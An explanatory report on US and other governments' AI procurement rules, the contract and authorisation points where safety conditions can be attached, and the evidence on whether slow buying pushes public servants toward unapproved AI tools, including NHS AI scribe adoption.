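# Government procurement rules and the safe adoption of AI in the public sector

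## How governments buy AI and where a safety condition can be attached

Public procurement, which US federal officials usually call acquisition, is the process by which a public body works out what it needs, invites companies to offer it, awards a contract and manages that contract until it ends. Governments get most of their AI this way. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors, and local governments probably rely on vendors more. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build their own AI. They bought it under the same decades-old rules that cover pencils and school buses.

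Procurement rules can slow the adoption of AI in government, because each step takes time and needs approval. They can also make AI safer, because the government can write safety conditions into the contracts that vendors must sign to sell to it.

In the US federal government, the main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers every executive agency. Agencies may add their own supplements. Two offices shape how agencies buy AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda on how agencies should manage themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the whole government can use.

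### One purchase, from need to closeout

Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to read claims and recommend which to approve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, splits a federal purchase into three phases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026): before award, award and after award. The agency's power over the vendor changes with each phase.

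Before award, the office that will use the system describes its need, and a contracting officer turns the description into a solicitation, the document that invites offers. Only a contracting officer may sign, administer or terminate a contract for the government under the rewritten first part of the FAR (Department of Energy, *Federal Acquisition Regulations System*, 2025). In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to involve people who know cybersecurity, privacy and law while preparing the solicitation. Agencies must also judge early whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", meaning that its output would be a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The claims reader would almost certainly be high-impact. The agency should then state in the solicitation what documentation it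 will want from vendors, such as a description of the system detailed enough for the agency to complete an impact assessment.

A safety condition costs an agency least when the agency sets it before awarding the contract, while several vendors are competing and can include the cost in their bids. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Defense Department first funded Maven, a system that picks out potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability fast. They then had no way to hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award the follow-on contracts.

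At award, a panel scores the offers, and the contracting officer negotiates and signs. At this stage, an agency can require demonstrations from vendors as well as promises. Vought told agencies to test the systems on offer as far as practicable, and to sign contracts that let them keep testing afterwards on data the vendor can't see. An acceptance test is one the buyer runs against agreed criteria before paying or deploying. Contracts must also bar the vendor from training publicly available models on the agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Vought encouraged but did not require some other protections, such as making a vendor roll back a new version that performs below the agreed standard.

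The cities had less room to negotiate. Their staff had to sign a contract before they could try a system behind a vendor's paywall. Once the systems were in use and harms appeared, three of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted the terms they had negotiated.

After award, the contracting officer is responsible for making sure both sides keep to the contract, and the vendor owes little beyond its terms. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that it had agreed to a maximum of five support calls. An agency that wants something new has to bargain for it. Changes to the FAR normally apply to solicitations issued on or after the date they take effect. A contracting officer may add them to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the vendor something in return. So a safety clause that the government adopts today applies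 to new contracts first. Work under an existing contract is normally not covered until that contract ends and a new one replaces it, unless a contracting officer negotiates the change sooner.

### Ordering from a contract somebody else negotiated

Agencies often skip much of the early work by using a contract vehicle, a standing agreement with prices and terms already in place. GSA's Federal Supply Schedule is a catalogue of such agreements with approved vendors, for anything from office furniture to medical equipment. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, which applies the same approach to government-wide deals for IT, including AI. GSA's expanded OneGov agreement with Anthropic gives federal agencies 40% off usage of the Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

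If GSA writes a testing duty into the main agreement, that duty applies to every order. Otherwise, the ordering agency has to negotiate its own or go without. The cities often went without such terms. Some had drafted AI clauses for their own contracts, but when they "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had already signed, they often didn't reopen the terms, so the new clauses didn't apply to those purchases.

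### How AI reaches a public servant's desk

Agencies sometimes acquire AI without setting out to buy it, a case not covered so far. GAO looked closely at 13 AI purchases in four agencies, including GSA's software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, which came with a chatbot for customer support. GSA officials told the auditors that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra; GSA had never listed it as a requirement.

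GAO describes a trade-off between speed and risk. Upgrades that vendors push arrive quickly, while a deliberate purchase can take long enough to slow adoption. But an agency that takes the upgrade without any AI terms in the contract runs a higher risk of unexpected costs and "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

The same thing can happen years into a contract, when a vendor switches on an AI feature in software that the agency already has. Vought asked agencies only to consider requiring notice before this happens. The memorandum doesn't apply to many of these features because it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Agencies decide whether a product is excluded by asking whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses besides AI. A word processor that corrects grammar would likely be excluded, but one that people use mainly for its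 AI would not. This distinction became harder to draw once vendors began building assistants into ordinary office software. GSA's June 2026 draft of its own AI clause also left out some embedded commercial AI, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

Public servants can also use AI through a free or personal account, by opening a chatbot in a browser and clicking to accept the vendor's terms of use. There is no solicitation or negotiation, and usually no record that the employer could check. Cheap paid tools can also bypass solicitation and negotiation, because cities let employees spend up to a set sum at their own discretion with a government purchasing card. One procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that this rule assumes the riskiest projects are the expensive ones, an assumption that fails for free AI. Another interviewee, an IT leader, recalled an employee who had used a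 free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might then have used it to improve its models.

Where local rules let staff choose cheap tools themselves, they can use an unchecked tool without breaking any rule. Not all of this is therefore unapproved use (staff using AI tools for work that their organisation has not checked or authorised, often called "shadow AI"). Some cities have extended review to such tools. One sends anything involving a vendor, including donations, through central review, and three have set up a separate AI review that can also cover free tools. The sample leans toward large cities, so these arrangements are probably rarer elsewhere.

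Only deliberate purchases go through the full procurement process, and the process is shorter if the agency orders from an existing contract vehicle.

### Duties, clauses and gates

A government can attach a safety condition in one of three places, which differ mainly in who must follow it and who can act on a failure.

A safety condition can be a duty on the buying agency, as in OMB's memoranda. These bind agencies, not vendors, so a vendor cannot breach one, and enforcement stays inside the government. OMB can press an agency, and an agency head can press the staff. GAO can audit agencies and publish what it finds, but it can't compel anyone to act. It made four recommendations in its April 2026 audit, and the agencies accepted all of them.

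A contract clause binds the vendor that signed it. The contracting officer enforces the clause and can terminate the contract over a breach. For serious or persistent failures, GSA staff can refer the vendor to an official with the power to suspend or debar it, which bars it from new federal contracts. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, issued the current procedure in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. It gives a vendor 30 days to answer a proposed debarment. The Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor liable for triple damages if it knowingly claims payment while misstating its compliance.

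A contract clause binds only the company that signed it, and in AI that company is often a reseller or an integrator that runs another company's model. Contracts deal with this through flowdown, which requires the main contractor to impose the clause on its own suppliers. Under GSA's June 2026 proposal for its AI clause, the duties would extend to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no direct contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

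New clauses normally go through public notice and comment, which is slow. A class deviation is a faster route that lets an agency depart from the codified rules in more than one contract before any formal rulemaking. When a deviation from the FAR needs approval from the FAR Council, the body that writes the regulation, the council has five business days to decide, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. If it does not respond in time, the agency may proceed. GSA used a deviation from its own supplement to introduce its AI clause, which covers large language models that process government data. Contracting staff could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

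The FAR Council has been rewriting the whole FAR since an executive order of April 2025, and most agencies now follow deviations for much of it too, instead of the codified text. The council is still turning the new text into permanent rules. Its latest batch of proposed rules covers 16 parts of the FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

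The main gate that federal AI must pass before anyone can run it is the authorisation to operate. Before an agency deploys an information system, one of its officials has to review the security risks and accept them in writing, and Vought's memorandum confirms that this requirement covers AI systems. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is a related gate for cloud services, which is how vendors deliver most commercial AI. GSA runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A vendor puts its service through one standard security assessment and agencies reuse the result, though each agency still issues its own authorisation.

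Authorisation gates are easy to enforce. If the official doesn't sign, the product stays off the agency's systems, and nobody has to prove a breach or go to court. But the review covers security, so a chatbot could protect its data perfectly, be authorised and still give claimants wrong answers. The gate also doesn't apply when an employee pastes a case file into a personal account on a personal phone.

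### Two claims and what would count as evidence

Advocates of procurement reform often argue that slow buying pushes public servants toward AI tools nobody has checked. There is good evidence that buying is slow. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". His remarks were probably partly promotional, since he was launching the policies meant to fix this. But officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed also complained that traditional timelines suit AI poorly, and senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a contract under the FAR can take two years to award.

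None of this shows what staff do while they wait. Better evidence would show that unapproved use is higher where approved tools come late or not at all, that it drops once an approved tool arrives, and that staff attribute it to the wait. If people with good approved tools use unapproved ones about as often, or if they do so because they prefer another product or have never read the policy, buying faster won't help much.

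The other claim is that governments can use purchase requirements to set conditions on evaluation, logging and incident reporting that work in practice. A clause in a regulation is weak evidence for this, and a clause in a signed contract is slightly better. Stronger evidence would be vendors handing over test results, logs or incident reports that agencies then act on, and a vendor losing money or work over a breach would be stronger still. The claim is weaker if agencies waive the clauses, vendors negotiate them away, or nobody checks whether vendors comply. A lack of penalties could mean that vendors comply or that nobody is checking, and it takes records of actual checks to know which.

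## Whether slow buying pushes public servants to unapproved AI

Even where buying is slow, we can conclude that it pushes public servants to unapproved AI only if staff without an approved tool turn to unapproved ones and cut back once an approved one arrives. We also need to rule out better explanations, such as a ban, missing guidance or the convenience of a chatbot people already use at home. There is little evidence on these points, and auditors in Ontario found the opposite of what we would expect if slow buying were the cause.

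### How long buying takes

Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that a contract can take two years to award. They blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can last up to a year, and said that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. The two-year figure may not be typical.

Measured times look much shorter. GAO reported in 2024 that the Defense Department's median time from solicitation to award was 29 days in fiscal year 2022 for contracts and orders worth between $250,000 and $50 million, down from 36 in 2019. For those worth $50 million or more, it was 255 days, up from 185. The Congressional Research Service, in *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*, cites an average of 322 days from the same audit for high-value purchases with competition.

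Both accounts can be right. GAO measured the time from solicitation to award, so its figures leave out the earlier market research and approvals that the VA leaders complained about, as well as any security authorisation after the award. The figures also cover all Defense Department purchases above $250,000, not just AI. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long AI purchases take from first need to first use, which is the wait that would matter to an employee.

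Procurement rules don't cause all of the delay either. Officials buying a system to detect anomalies on federal networks told GAO that trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their acquisition tasks.

The effect of delay on safety is easier to document for agencies than for individual employees. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a language model to help communities draft disaster plans. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't meet their deadlines by awarding a new contract, so they ordered from an existing one. That contract's terms limited what they could ask for, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after award. In this case, a slow process pushed public servants toward AI with weaker checks, but the purchase was official.

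Some unapproved use begins too soon after a tool's launch for faster buying to prevent it. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Between 1 December 2022 and 30 June 2023, devices belonging to Australia's Department of Defence, which had not approved ChatGPT, connected to OpenAI's website 5,630 times, as The Mandarin reported in *Defence staff used ChatGPT thousands of times without authorisation*. Some of those connections probably went to OpenAI's other pages, since the count covers the whole domain. Few governments could have bought, secured and rolled out an alternative within those seven months.

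### What the surveys count

Several surveys have found that public servants adopted AI before their employers did. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI at work and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 70% and 32% in the US, and 55% and 36% in the UK.

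The researchers concluded that workers had led much of the adoption. They think workers whose employers supply no tool are probably using consumer products on consumer terms. That's a reasonable inference, but they don't report asking whether employers allowed the tools. South Africa had the highest rates of both employer adoption (just over half) and individual use (84%), so individual use is not just a substitute for official provision. About a third of the respondents worked in education and a fifth in healthcare, which makes the sample a poor match for the civil servants whom federal procurement rules cover.

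KPMG in Canada surveyed 349 public servants, mainly leaders and senior staff, in July and August 2025. Only 22% said their organisation had implemented AI tools, though another 32% said it was running pilots or experimenting. Of the 48% who used AI for work, 50% (about 84 people) relied on publicly available tools, 33% on tools from their employer and 17% on both.

Some of that use may have been within the rules, as it was in the US cities that let staff choose cheap tools themselves. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* advises agencies on managing staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that not every use breaks the rules.

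A Thomson Reuters survey comes closer to measuring unapproved use, because it counted people who said they used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that about 27% of government professionals said they did, compared with 34% of professionals across all industries. Butler attributes the practice partly to lengthy procurement and approval cycles, but the article has no data on whether people in slower agencies do it more. If slow government buying were the main cause, one would expect government to have the higher figure. The lower figure doesn't refute the claim, though, because stricter rules, more cautious staff or less AI use overall could be holding it down.

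The most directly relevant survey is Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Public First scored workplaces on "enablement", meaning access to approved tools, technical support and investment. Where enablement was low, 64% of enthusiastic AI users reported using personal logins, and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. Public First takes this as a clear sign that gaps in access drive unapproved use.

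There are two problems with this. Public First gives no matching figures for enthusiasts in well-equipped workplaces, so there is nothing to compare the 64% and 70% with. The enablement score also seems partly circular, because Public First lists the use of workplace tools "rather than personal or shadow systems" among the things it evaluates. If so, a lot of unapproved use would itself lower a workplace's score, and finding a lot of it in low-scoring workplaces would be weak evidence that poor enablement causes it.

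Public First also found that, in low-enablement organisations, 33% of people who use AI in their personal lives never use it at work. The lack of a tool seems to lead some people to work around their employer and others to go without AI.

Self-reporting and online recruitment probably distort these figures in opposite directions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI against their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Some of those people presumably hide it from pollsters too, which would make the true figure higher. Recruiting through online panels probably inflates the figures. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited their respondents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they warn that such people may be more comfortable with technology. A Hoover Institution survey of US civil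 servants found that one in four used generative AI at work, compared with 70% in Esnaashari and colleagues' American sample. The surveys differ in timing and population, but a gap that wide is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

The sponsors have an interest in the result. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the Public First index. Thomson Reuters sells software to government professionals, and KPMG advises public bodies on adopting AI. These interests probably affect the choice of questions and the recommendations, though they don't mean that anyone invented a number. Public First, for instance, tells leaders to make sure procurement rules encourage cloud-based AI products.

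Network traffic data don't depend on staff admitting what they use. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in UK local government, one participant reported well over a thousand users a month going from the council's network to ChatGPT. Others described colleagues using it "secretly" or "unsafely". This shows that unapproved use is common in at least one council, but not why people do it.

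### What happens when an approved tool arrives

The clearest test would be to count how often one agency's staff visited public chatbots before and after they got an approved tool. No government seems to have published that count, so the evidence has to come from rougher comparisons.

In KPMG's survey, roughly a third of the 84 or so respondents who used an AI tool from their employer also used public tools. Among the other 265 or so, about a third used public tools. This comparison is biased toward finding that supplying a tool makes no difference, because everyone who uses an employer's tool is an AI user, while many of the others don't use AI at all and wouldn't have used a public tool anyway. The survey does show that many people use public tools alongside the official one.

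Ontario is a harder case for the claim. Its government had one approved generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), found that staff used it far less than unapproved sites. Between April and August 2025, staff visited 400 AI websites. Microsoft's Defender security software gave 244 of them a score that the auditors treated as unsafe. (This is about 60% of the sites, not of the visits.)

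An approved tool was available, but people mostly used other tools. The Ontario government had done little beyond providing it. According to HCAMag's *Ontario's AI wake-up call*, the government set no adoption targets, shared no usage figures with senior officials and took no action on the low uptake. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed its optional AI training. Ontario is good evidence that providing a tool isn't enough. A tool that staff knew about and liked might have been used more.

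The nearest thing to before-and-after data comes from Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic in all industries. Over about a year, the share of generative AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share on accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. At first sight, this fits the claim that slow buying pushes public servants to unapproved AI.

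But the number of users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. An organisation that started with 100 users, 78 of them with personal accounts, would have 300 users a year later, 141 of them (47%) with personal accounts. By this rough estimate, the number of people using personal accounts nearly doubled while their share fell.

Netskope's European figures, which Help Net Security reported in *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, show less change. The share of people using AI apps directly rose from 35% to 65%, while the share of those users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%. Multiplying the two shares shows that about 28% of everyone used AI apps through personal accounts in both years.

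Managed accounts may still have helped a lot, since without them personal use might have tripled too. Or they may mostly have taken in new users and changed few existing habits. Organisations also blocked apps during the year, with 90% blocking at least some, so it's hard to credit the approved tools alone for the falling share. The proportion of users who switch between personal and managed accounts rose from 4% to 9%. Netskope thinks this means managed versions still lack convenience or features that people want.

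Queensland could have provided better evidence. Its government chatbot, QChat, opened to public servants in February 2024 and had logged more than 383,000 conversations from nearly 19,000 users by the time of a state audit. But Everingham reported in *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards* that the auditors found the transport department, with over 3,000 of those users, had set up no monitoring controls and did not track activity on the dashboards it had. The conversation counts show that people wanted the approved tool, but not whether they stopped using ChatGPT.

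### AI scribes in the NHS

Doctors in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offer the best-documented case of staff adopting an AI tool before their employer was ready. The tool, an AI scribe, saves doctors typing by listening to a consultation, transcribing it and drafting the clinical note. In an NHS-sponsored trial at nine London sites, covering more than 17,000 patient encounters, clinicians with a scribe spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026).

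In April 2025, NHS bodies published guidance that encouraged the use of AI scribes. On 9 June, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, sent a much sterner letter. He wrote that products that did not comply with NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", and complained that vendors were approaching NHS organisations without having met basic governance standards. Healthcare Management quoted both passages in *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*.

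According to the letter, any scribe that summarised consultations had to be registered as at least a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category. Before deploying it, an organisation had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment. The organisation or the individual clinician was liable for a non-compliant product.

A hospital with a digital team can manage this, but general practitioners (GPs) mostly work in small practices that choose and govern their own AI scribes. SSLMCs, a local committee representing GPs, told practices that each deployment needed a trained clinical safety officer, but that it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint one. The advanced training cost £475 and places were limited. The committee recommended asking the regional NHS board for help, but noted that many boards couldn't yet provide it consistently.

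GPs kept using scribes anyway, although estimates of how many vary a lot. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one a few weeks later. Use is unlikely to have grown that much in a month. The two studies recruited through different online networks for doctors, neither sample was random, and the second skewed young and male.

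Neither team checked whether the scribes in use were compliant, so neither figure measures unapproved use, though there are strong hints that it was common. GPs in the later survey named 34 different scribes, and Derksen and colleagues write that only a handful had proactively met NHS standards. The quality of the notes is a concern, because 14% of the scribe users whom Blease and colleagues surveyed rated the errors they saw as significant to critical.

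The official warning seems to have had little direct effect. Of the 136 GPs who had given up a scribe, 12 mentioned official communication as a reason. More common reasons were a lack of support from their practice (44) and worries about legal liability (38). So some doctors stopped using AI because they lacked official backing, much as Public First found among people who use AI only at home.

The survey couldn't show how many GPs chose a scribe because they had no approved alternative, since that wasn't among its listed reasons. The reasons GPs did give had little to do with waiting. Among current users, 63% cited a colleague's recommendation, 26% said their practice had commissioned the scribe and 13% said a regional health board had.

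An earlier survey of 2,108 GPs, Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, separated AI tools supplied by a practice from tools that doctors had found for themselves. It found that 13% of GPs used only practice tools, 11% used only their own and 4% used both. So about 24% of the GPs who used a practice tool also used their own, compared with about 13% of other GPs. This comparison has the same flaw as the Canadian one, since keen doctors will tend to use both. Still, the figures don't suggest that GPs use their own tools only until an official one arrives.

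NHS England responded with a registry of suppliers. Price-Forbes called it a "tactical response" to the use of scribes when he announced it in autumn 2025, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* (2025). He said it would launch that week, but NHS England published the list, with 19 suppliers, on 16 January 2026, seven months after the warning letter. By mid-2026 it had 30.

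The registry makes buying a little easier. Suppliers certify their own compliance and submit evidence, including a medical device registration, an assessment against NHS technology criteria and proof of benefit in an NHS setting. There is no central contract, and NHS England says that each local body must still run its own procurement and remains responsible for all assurance. The registry gives small practices a better shortlist, but it does not supply a safety officer to those without one.

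One of the obstacles largely went away on 29 July 2026, when the UK's medicines regulator published new guidance. The same day, in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England told its organisations that some scribes that only transcribe and summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The June 2025 letter had allowed these scribes only if they were registered as medical devices, so a GP who used an unregistered one after the letter was breaking a requirement that no longer applied to it thirteen months later. The clinical safety and data protection duties remained, so the change did not make every earlier use acceptable.

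It is not known whether unapproved use fell after the registry. In August 2026 IT Brief reported on a scribe vendor's survey of NHS staff, in which 65% said they had largely found their own way with AI tools. That figure covers all AI tools, and some of those staff may have been using tools that had been checked.

The case supports a narrower version of the claim. Doctors wanted a useful tool, but the NHS took a long time to say which ones were safe and then changed part of its answer. Doctors were waiting for assurance, meaning somebody competent to check the product and take responsibility for it. Shorter tenders would not have solved this, because a practice could already buy an AI scribe quickly, and that contributed to the problem.

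### Leaks through public chatbots

The underlying concern is that staff will paste confidential information into tools their employer doesn't control. The council employees in *Fault Lines* described colleagues putting sensitive internal case notes into public AI models, even though national guidance in 2024 had told civil servants never to enter sensitive or personal data. Such notes can be highly private because councils work in areas such as social care and children's services.

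It is much harder to show that a slow purchase led to the leak. It is unclear from the council interviews whether the staff involved had asked for an approved tool or already had one. In the best-known corporate case, Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. ChatGPT had been out for about a year at most, so there had been little time for slow buying to contribute to the leak.

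Approved tools can also expose sensitive data. The data protection that made Copilot Chat acceptable for Ontario's staff worked only if they opened it in the default browser. According to HCAMag, opening it in Chrome or Firefox automatically bypassed the feature that keeps sensitive data out of the training of external models. An employee could have followed the policy on which chatbot to use and still lost the protection. Buying the tool sooner would have introduced this flaw earlier, because the process lacked a check on how staff would open it.

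### Bans, guidance and convenience

Some use is unapproved because of a ban, and faster procurement can't fix that. Doctors in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups said that some regional NHS boards forbid all AI while others encourage it. In Sweden, physicians are not authorised under EU medical device law to use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for clinical purposes, as Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*. This would still be the case if a hospital bought ChatGPT. Bans do keep some people from using AI. In KPMG's survey, 12% of Canadian non-users said their employer prohibited it.

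Missing guidance is a more serious rival explanation. More than half of the workers that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed said there was not enough guidance on AI. Only 8% of the British workers had heard of the government's main framework for generative AI, more than a year after its publication. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* reports that public servants in the Public First survey most often wanted clear guidance (38%), followed closely by easier tools (36%), with dedicated budget last (12%). Workers who have never heard of a policy can't be knowingly working around it, and faster procurement won't do much to change their behaviour.

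Convenience and habit matter too, and their effects are hard to separate from those of delay. People who use ChatGPT at home already know how it works. In a Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey of US hospital staff, nearly 20% had used an unauthorised AI tool, and some said curiosity was a reason. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that a subscription at $20 or $30 a month is also far too small for procurement offices in many US states to notice. Forrester also says that employees use AI to get around slow purchasing and long security reviews, which is probably true of some, but it gives no data on how many.

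Slow buying probably causes some unapproved AI use, especially where staff have a pressing task, no approved tool for it and no practical way to get one checked, as was roughly the case for GPs in 2025. But slow buying is unlikely to be the main cause. Australian defence staff were visiting OpenAI's site before anyone could have bought an alternative, Ontario's staff preferred other sites when they had an approved one, and government professionals report less unapproved use than professionals in general. An agency that only halves the time it takes to award contracts could easily find, as Ontario did, that staff still prefer other sites. It has a better chance of reducing unapproved use if it also picks a tool staff want to use, tells them about it and trains them.

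Agencies could test this with their own traffic logs. The US tax agency's inspector general, TIGTA, has recommended that the agency keep identifying visits to outside generative AI sites in its logs and restrict further access to them. An agency that saved such logs for a few months before and after launching an approved tool, without changing its blocking rules during that time, could see whether those visits fell.

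## What happens when buying is made faster

Faster buying may do little to reduce unapproved AI use, but it would still be worthwhile if agencies bought just as well. Economists have studied whether they do for ordinary goods and building works, often by looking at value thresholds. Officials must run a full competition for contracts above a set value, but below it the law lets them use a quick procedure and, in many countries, choose which firms to invite. Economists call this extra freedom "discretion" and estimate its effects by comparing contracts on either side of the threshold, or before and after a government moves it.

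### What looser rules do to price and quality

The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial in Punjab, Pakistan, which Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat published in 2021. It covered about 600 procurement officers who bought everyday supplies for public offices. The researchers shifted authority to a random group of these officers from the auditors who approve their spending. Officers with more autonomy paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, so the checks themselves seem to have caused much of the waste.

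*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2022) found a similar result in US federal contracting. It studied a 2011 change that raised the threshold for simplified buying from $100,000 to $150,000. Contracts between those values had previously needed a formal evaluation plan, scored proposals and a round of negotiation. After the change, officers could work from informal quotations. The newly simplified contracts had cost overruns about $2,800 (32%) smaller and delays 5.7 days (7%) shorter, relative to smaller contracts that the change did not affect. An index that combined these with other measures improved by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

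Overruns and delays measure how well a contract ran, not how good the product was, so Carril compared them with the ratings that agencies' chief information officers had given 390 IT projects. Better-rated projects tended to have contracts that ran better.

The higher threshold also led to roughly 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth over $500 million. Officials had apparently been going without some purchases to avoid the full procedure. This is some of the better evidence that slow buying leaves needs unmet, although Carril's data can't show whether staff met those needs in other ways.

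Hungary's experience was much worse. In 2011 its parliament let agencies skip open auctions for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints (about $90,000) and invite firms of their choice instead. The share of contracts awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5% to over half. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found that agencies deliberately set contract values below the threshold, so simply comparing contracts on either side of it would confuse the effect of discretion with the kind of agency that wanted it. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that discretion raised prices by 8% and reduced the productivity of the winning firms by 12%. Agencies were also willing to give up more of a contract's value to gain discretion when a politically connected firm took part. These figures are from a draft, but the published version, Szucs (2024),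 in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, also found higher prices, less productive winners and gains for connected firms.

In Carril's model, the best US threshold is $345,000, more than double the one in force when the data end. In the Hungarian draft's model, the best threshold is around 6 million forints, about a quarter of the actual one. The results probably point in opposite directions because different kinds of officials hold the discretion. In the US model, officials whose goals match their agency's handle over 82% of purchases, and the rules mostly hinder them.

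The evidence from Italy is mixed. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo compared public works above and below a threshold below which buyers had some choice over which firms to invite. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly but did not worsen outcomes. In a VoxEU column, the researchers reported no effect on the winning discount, cost overruns or the chance that a local firm won, and found that contractors who won again delivered faster. That looks more like buyers rewarding good work than favouritism. But *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2018) found that when a reform gave Italian municipalities more discretion, more contracts went to firms with a local politician among their managers or shareholders, and the winning firms were less productive.

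Research from 2025 and 2026 leans toward caution about relaxing procurement rules. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied Czech construction contracts before and after the thresholds changed in 2012 and 2016, and found that limiting discretion lowered final prices. According to *Growth by Intervention* (2026), a study of Hungarian construction that discusses the Czech results, the saving disappears when the contract goes to a politically connected firm.

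Colombia's thresholds move every January with the minimum wage, and the cluster of contracts just below the line moves with them, which makes manipulation easy to spot. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimated that officials had placed about 3,200 purchases just below the threshold for an open tender. These purchases drew an average of 3.52 bidders and won discounts of 4.6%, compared with 6.97 bidders and 8.7% for purchases just above the threshold. Nearly half of the purchases placed below the threshold ended up above it, because Colombian law lets buyers enlarge a contract by up to 50% after award. Some of the gap in bidders and discounts may reflect the type of purchase that officials choose to manipulate, not just the procedure.

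### Why AI may be different

None of these studies covered AI purchases, and there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to AI. A ream of paper is much the same whoever buys it, and anyone can see whether a road is late, but it is much harder to tell whether a language model does its job well. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet because the services vary so much. Discretion helps when officials know something the rules don't account for, but many officials don't have that knowledge about AI. Those buying a system to help assess veterans' benefits claims, for example, struggled even to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical experts.

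A road contract largely ends when the road is finished, but an AI service can change or become less reliable for as long as the agency uses it. If the contract leaves out the right to test the service later, the resulting costs may not appear until long after the award. The studies also measure only costs to the government. If a model's error leads an agency to wrongly refuse someone's benefits, the claimant loses the money, and the contract can still finish on time and on budget.

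Carril's US study also leaves out research contracts and orders under standing agreements such as GSA's schedules, both common ways to buy AI. The 2011 change probably made little difference to off-the-shelf software, because agencies could already use simplified buying for commercial products up to a much higher limit ($7 million when Carril was writing).

On the other hand, delay may do more harm when buying AI than when buying roads, since an AI product can be out of date by the time the agency signs. A senior GSA official compared today's market to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista. An agency would want to buy quickly and be able to stop using a product without a long delay.

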